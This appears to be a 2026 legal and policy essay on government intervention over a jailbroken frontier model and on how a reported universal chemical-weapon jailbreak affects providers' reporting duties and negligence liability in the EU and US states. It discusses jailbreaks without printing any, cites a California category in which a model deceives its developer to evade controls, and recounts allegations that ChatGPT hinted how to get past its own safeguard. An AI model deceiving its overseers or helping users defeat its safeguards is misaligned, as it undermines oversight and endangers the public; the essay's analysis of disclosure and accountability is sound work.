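President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies may let national security agencies examine their most cyber-capable systems early, but that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The Commerce Department therefore relied on export law for the power to stop Fable 5.

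Anthropic had been working with government testers for nearly two years, and American officials were among those who tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The government still stopped the model three days after its release. More testing might have found the Amazon technique sooner, but Anthropic and the government would still have had no agreement on how serious it was.

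Anthropic's promises of 30 June are mostly meant to catch problems earlier. For models that advance the frontier in national security areas, it will give selected agencies expanded access to the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with its engineers working alongside the government's. Agencies can also test the safeguards it builds in response to a jailbreak, and will get a share of its computing power for their research. Fortune (2026) interpreted the announcement as an attempt to settle security concerns in advance and avoid another delayed release. Anthropic did not commit to withdrawing a model at any given level on its own scale.

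By July, officials were going further than the order's voluntary window suggested. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. It had also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republication of CNBC's story. Both statements could be true, because a company that has watched the government switch off a competitor may treat a request as an order. A person familiar with the June dispute had already told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

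The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants it released, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the framework can design its tests to fit, while a small one has to guess what it requires. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists among the unknowns which models it covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would affect Britain's AI Security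 Institute, whose testers found a jailbreak of Fable 5 before the model's release.

The accord six technology companies signed with the administration doesn't fill the gap. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The controls the White House described are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They cover what a model does on its own and set no limit on what a user may get it to do.

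No public American rule specifies which jailbreaks would force a developer to withdraw a model. The clearest guidance is still an unnamed official's remark that anything at Mythos's level or above must go through the administration. CNAS suggests matching the response to the risk. The mildest response would be to fix the individual jailbreak, followed by changing the safeguards more broadly, then limiting access to users who have proved their identity, and finally withdrawing the model from the public. Officials could also help likely targets strengthen their own systems during the repair. In June the government went almost directly to the most severe step.

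Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a transparent, fair process that applies equally to every developer. Congress could pass such a law. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found no clear plan a month later. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, had declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, and some of his party's incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction.

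## What a reported jailbreak changes in the provider's legal position

Suppose in March 2027 a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a leading chatbot to give instructions for a chemical weapon. She emails the provider the prompt and some redacted answers. Nobody is known to have used the jailbreak to hurt people.

Laws on advanced AI models mostly require a report only after harm has occurred, so a provider would rarely have to pass an email reporting a jailbreak on to a regulator. But it may have to reassess the risk and be more careful about its public claims. If someone later carries out an attack, the email could also become important evidence against the provider.

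### What the email triggers in Europe

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. These are events in which a model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to harm such as a death, a serious injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The researcher's email describes no such harm, so the jailbreak it reports isn't a serious incident.

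A reported jailbreak may be evidence of a near miss, which the European Commission (2025) defines in the Code's glossary as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". A careful test by someone who does not intend to make a weapon is a doubtful example. If the provider searches its logs and finds that a stranger used the same method to ask for a nerve agent, that use is a much stronger example.

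A provider probably has to reassess the risk after a jailbreak is reported. According to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a provider must review its safety framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe the framework is no longer adequate, for example because its safeguards have become "materially less effective". It must also update its Model Report if something has materially undermined its argument that the model was safe enough to release. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons would undermine that argument if the argument relied on a classifier that the jailbreak defeats. The jailbreak would matter less if the provider had shown that the model was too weak in chemistry to be dangerous.

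The email can also lead to a duty to fix the flaw, but only after the company concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable. The Code sets no firm deadline for reaching that conclusion. The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to update its Model Report, and must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

Near misses involving "a similar model" may also be grounds for an update. If the researcher's method works on a competitor's chatbot and she tells the competitor, that company may have to reassess its model. A confidentiality agreement that stops her from telling the competitor therefore delays its legal duty to act.

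The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical tools. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that duty doesn't cover incidents involving general-purpose models, which come under Article 55.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a chatbot

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act looks more promising because it covers flaws as well as injuries. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

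The Act covers hardware and software placed on the EU market, and any remote data processing that a product needs to work. A chatbot used only through a website is therefore probably outside it. A chatbot's phone or desktop app is software that people install, and it can't do much without the model on the provider's servers, so there is a good argument that the Act covers both the app and the model.

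Even then, the researcher's email probably wouldn't trigger the duty to report. That duty applies when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in someone's system without permission, and she is not a malicious actor. It is also doubtful that this kind of jailbreak counts as a vulnerability under the Act. The Act mainly covers the security of products and of the data and networks connected to them, and instructions for a chemical weapon can endanger people without compromising the app. A jailbreak that let an attacker take over other users' accounts would fit that definition much better.

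### The American definitions

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
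- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last item can apply before anyone gets hurt, and it doesn't describe a jailbreak, in which a user gets around the safeguards. The email therefore doesn't require the provider to file a report in California.

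The state can also fine a provider that promised in its published framework to re-evaluate a model after a universal jailbreak and fails to do so. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A provider that claimed in February to know of no universal jailbreak for chemical weapons may have been honest, but it will have difficulty relying on that exception if it repeats the claim after confirming the researcher's finding.

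New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition as California but sets a shorter deadline. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives a developer 72 hours after it determines that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its formal decision, but the deadline applies only if the event is an incident.

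An earlier version of the RAISE Act would probably have covered the email. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the definition in the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 included the critical failure of a technical control and the unauthorised use of a model. Neither had to cause harm, as long as the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", in the wording published by the New York State Senate. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that the governor signed the Act that December after negotiating changes with legislators, who introduced them in January 2026. The amended Act no longer has the broader definition.

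There was a reasonable case for narrowing the duty to report jailbreaks. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for a single model, and a state office that received a separate report on each would have struggled to find the important ones. But the amendment also excluded the most serious jailbreaks, which legislators could have kept within the duty.

Illinois will also require developers to report critical safety incidents, with a 72-hour deadline for notifying the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Davis Wright Tremaine lists incident reporting among the duties that start in January 2028, although other parts of the law apply from 2027. The law's definitions closely match those in California and New York, so the email alone probably wouldn't require a report in Illinois either.

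All three states let members of the public report incidents, so the researcher could try reporting the jailbreak to an agency herself. In Illinois, she would have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, according to Morrison Foerster. An unused jailbreak apparently doesn't qualify. Neither the California nor the New York law requires the agency to review a report from the public.

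### When someone gets hurt

Now suppose that on 22 March, three weeks after the email, a man uses the same jailbreak to make a toxic gas and kills a neighbour. On 24 March the police show the provider his conversations with the chatbot.

Under the EU's Code, the provider has 10 days from learning of the model's involvement, so its initial report is due by 3 April. It must report if a causal link is reasonably likely, even without proof. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

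The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. By the final report, the company must also analyse the root cause, including any way the user got around the safeguards, and describe related patterns such as near misses. The company would find it hard to leave the researcher's email out of that analysis. If it did nothing for three weeks, the AI Office should be able to see this from the company's own account.

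One death probably still doesn't count as a critical safety incident in California or New York. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Because these numbers are part of the definition, the more natural reading is that the harm has to reach that scale. A prosecutor could still argue that any death caused by expert-level help with a chemical weapon is harm from such a risk.

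| Rule | Email alone | One person dies | Sixty people suffer serious injuries in one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No incident report; probably a new risk assessment | Initial report within 10 days | Initial report within 15 days, or 10 if anyone dies |
| California SB 53 | No report | Probably no report | Report within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | No report | Probably no report | Report within 72 hours |
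| Illinois SB 315 | Probably no report | Probably no report | Report within 72 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No report | Probably no report | Probably no report |

The three states also require a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and New York, an attack that hasn't happened yet usually isn't a critical safety incident, so this duty probably wouldn't cover a man who is still mixing chemicals in his kitchen.

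### How the email affects a negligence claim

The neighbour's family could sue even if no reporting law applied. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases typically combine product liability with negligence claims over the lack of reasonable safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie. The email would affect both, but would matter most in negligence, where a company is responsible only for risks it could reasonably have foreseen.

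Without the email, the family would have to prove that the provider should have expected a jailbreak to produce chemical-weapon instructions. That may not be difficult, because leading providers already acknowledge that users can sometimes get past their safeguards, and some pay people to find ways of doing so. It would be harder to show that the provider should have found this particular weakness among the millions of possible ones. With the email, the family would not have to show this, because the provider already knew what the weakness was and what it could produce.

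American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if it fails to take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack would cause a loss of $500 million. Before the email, the provider has reason to put the chance of an attack by this route at one in a million over the next month, which makes the expected loss $500. After the email, it has reason to put the chance at one in a thousand, and the expected loss becomes $500,000. If a temporary classifier would cost $100,000, including the harm done by refusing legitimate chemistry questions, the provider should install it.

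The email also reduces B, because the provider no longer has to search for the flaw. Courts rarely have real figures to put into the formula, but it helps explain why the same inaction can be reasonable before the email and careless after it.

The provider would still have time to respond. It receives many exaggerated claims about jailbreaks, and it can reasonably check one before changing a product that millions of people use. If the attack came the day after the email, the family would have a weak argument that the company was too slow. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the government's order over Fable 5, so a company that did nothing for three months would need a good explanation. An unanswered email could also help the family seek punitive damages, which in California can depend on whether the company consciously disregarded other people's safety.

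The email would help the family less if the attacker used a different jailbreak from the one reported. The provider could then argue that fixing the reported one would have made no difference. The family would have to show that a competent repair would have blocked both methods, perhaps because they exploited the same weakness.

A strict product liability claim doesn't require proof of notice, but such proof can still help the plaintiff. In a design-defect case, for example, the emailed jailbreak report and a later fix could show that a safer design was feasible.

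Europe's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than many American courts have so far by expressly treating software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, including software that people use over the internet, but its recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. A provider might argue that weapons instructions are information, while a claimant would reply that the defect was in the safeguard that should have withheld them. No court seems to have decided between these arguments.

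### Whether the jailbreak shifts the blame to the user

The provider's most obvious defence is that a criminal killed the neighbour. Courts sometimes accept that a later crime breaks the chain of causation between a company's carelessness and the harm. They are much less likely to accept this if the company should have guarded against that very crime.

In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway of an apartment building in Washington. The landlord had reduced security at the entrances even though it knew criminals were attacking tenants in the shared areas. A federal appeals court held that the landlord owed its tenants reasonable protection. The intruder's crime didn't excuse the landlord, because its failure to provide that protection had made that kind of crime more likely.

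A chatbot's safeguards against weapons requests exist to stop people who want weapons. If a provider carelessly fails to fix a known weakness and such a person exploits it, his crime is a poor reason to excuse the provider. But the court in *Kline* relied partly on the relationship between landlord and tenant, and a chatbot company has no similar relationship with the victim.

The provider could also argue that its chatbot made no difference, because the killer could have used instructions from a website. This is a form of the uplift argument, and it could be a better defence than blaming the jailbreak. The family would need an expert to compare the chatbot's instructions with public sources and with what the killer did.

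*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known case in which a provider has blamed a user for getting around its safeguards. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed his "misuse" of the product. It said he had broken its terms, which prohibit bypassing safeguards and require anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent. It also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

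The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's own responses had indicated what kind of explanation would get it to answer. If that is right, "circumvention" overstates what Adam did, because the product helped him get past its safeguard. OpenAI replies that its safeguards repeatedly worked and that he ignored them. No court seems to have ruled on this defence yet.

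Misuse usually excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. A rule against jailbreaks in the terms of service shows that the provider disapproved of them, but also that it expected some users to try them. A report describing the exact method makes it even harder to call that method unforeseeable.

The neighbour's family would be in a different position from the Raines. Adam Raine was a user, so OpenAI can argue that he accepted its terms and was partly responsible for his own death. The neighbour accepted no terms and did nothing wrong, so the killer's breach of contract shouldn't count against the neighbour. But the killer deliberately killed someone else, which gives the provider a better argument that the crime broke the chain of causation. New York's RAISE Act leaves room for that argument by expressly preserving a large developer's right to claim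 that someone else is responsible for the harm.

### Why a provider might prefer not to know

If a report can become evidence of carelessness, a company has some reason to avoid receiving it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might not document their models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the same fear may explain why some companies don't answer people who report jailbreaks.

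Their main example is Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to xAI about a chemical-weapon jailbreak. By his account, he received only an automated reply. That doesn't show that xAI's lawyers wanted the report ignored, since the safety team may have had too few people. Ignoring an emailed report would also be a poor legal strategy, because Barton-Cooper has a copy, the automated reply suggests that the message arrived, and a court could decide that the company should have read it. A company that wanted to avoid knowing about jailbreaks would do better to provide no suitable address for reports and to exclude jailbreaks from its bounty. Several providers do exclude them, though Google, at least, has given other reasons.

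American evidence law only partly reduces this problem. Courts generally don't let claimants use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was careless beforehand, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. The rule doesn't exclude reports that the company received before the accident, and California doesn't apply it to strict product liability claims.

Companies can also support laws that limit their liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against it, and a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

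A limit on liability would give companies less reason to fear a record of jailbreak reports. But it would also give them less reason to act on those reports, and the neighbour's family would gain nothing from the record if they couldn't sue. A limit for mass harm would be especially odd, since it would protect companies most where a jailbreak could do the most damage.

### Three ways to encourage reports

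Legislators could instead give a provider legal credit for fixing jailbreaks promptly. For example, a court could presume that a provider had acted reasonably if it confirmed the report within a few days, added temporary protection and warned other affected companies. A plaintiff could still try to prove otherwise. A careful provider would then have less to fear from a report, and could use its records in its defence. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a fix. If blocking the researcher's exact prompt were enough, a provider could earn the credit with an hour's work while easy variations still worked.

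A duty to run a reporting channel would deal more directly with companies that prefer not to know. Current rules require very little. SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, but doesn't require them to reply. The EU's Code requires signatories to tell users and other outsiders about direct channels for reporting serious incidents "if available". It lists bug bounties only as an example of how to monitor a model after release.

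The Cyber Resilience Act is a better model. From December 2027, manufacturers must provide a contact address for vulnerability reports and have a policy on coordinated disclosure. A similar rule for jailbreaks could require a provider to acknowledge each report and record how it responded. Providers would receive many worthless reports, but AI companies are well equipped to sort them.

Confidential reporting to a regulator would help most when a jailbreak is dangerous and nobody has yet used it. American law already requires something similar for ordinary consumer goods. A manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. It can't wait for an injury, and the law restricts what the commission may publish about the report. Legislators could adopt a similar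 rule for universal jailbreaks that get chatbots to help with weapons of mass destruction. This would exclude the hundreds of less serious cases that New York's broad original definition included.

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so journalists can't get them through records requests, but a claimant may still be able to get the company's own copy during a lawsuit. The EU's Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to European data-protection law, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but cautions that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice.

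Legislators could go further and bar claimants from using the report itself while letting them use the underlying facts. The family could still obtain the researcher's email and ask what the company did after receiving it, but couldn't treat the company's decision to tell the regulator as an admission of fault. The regulator should also accept a copy of the email directly from the researcher, so it can check whether the company reported what she found.
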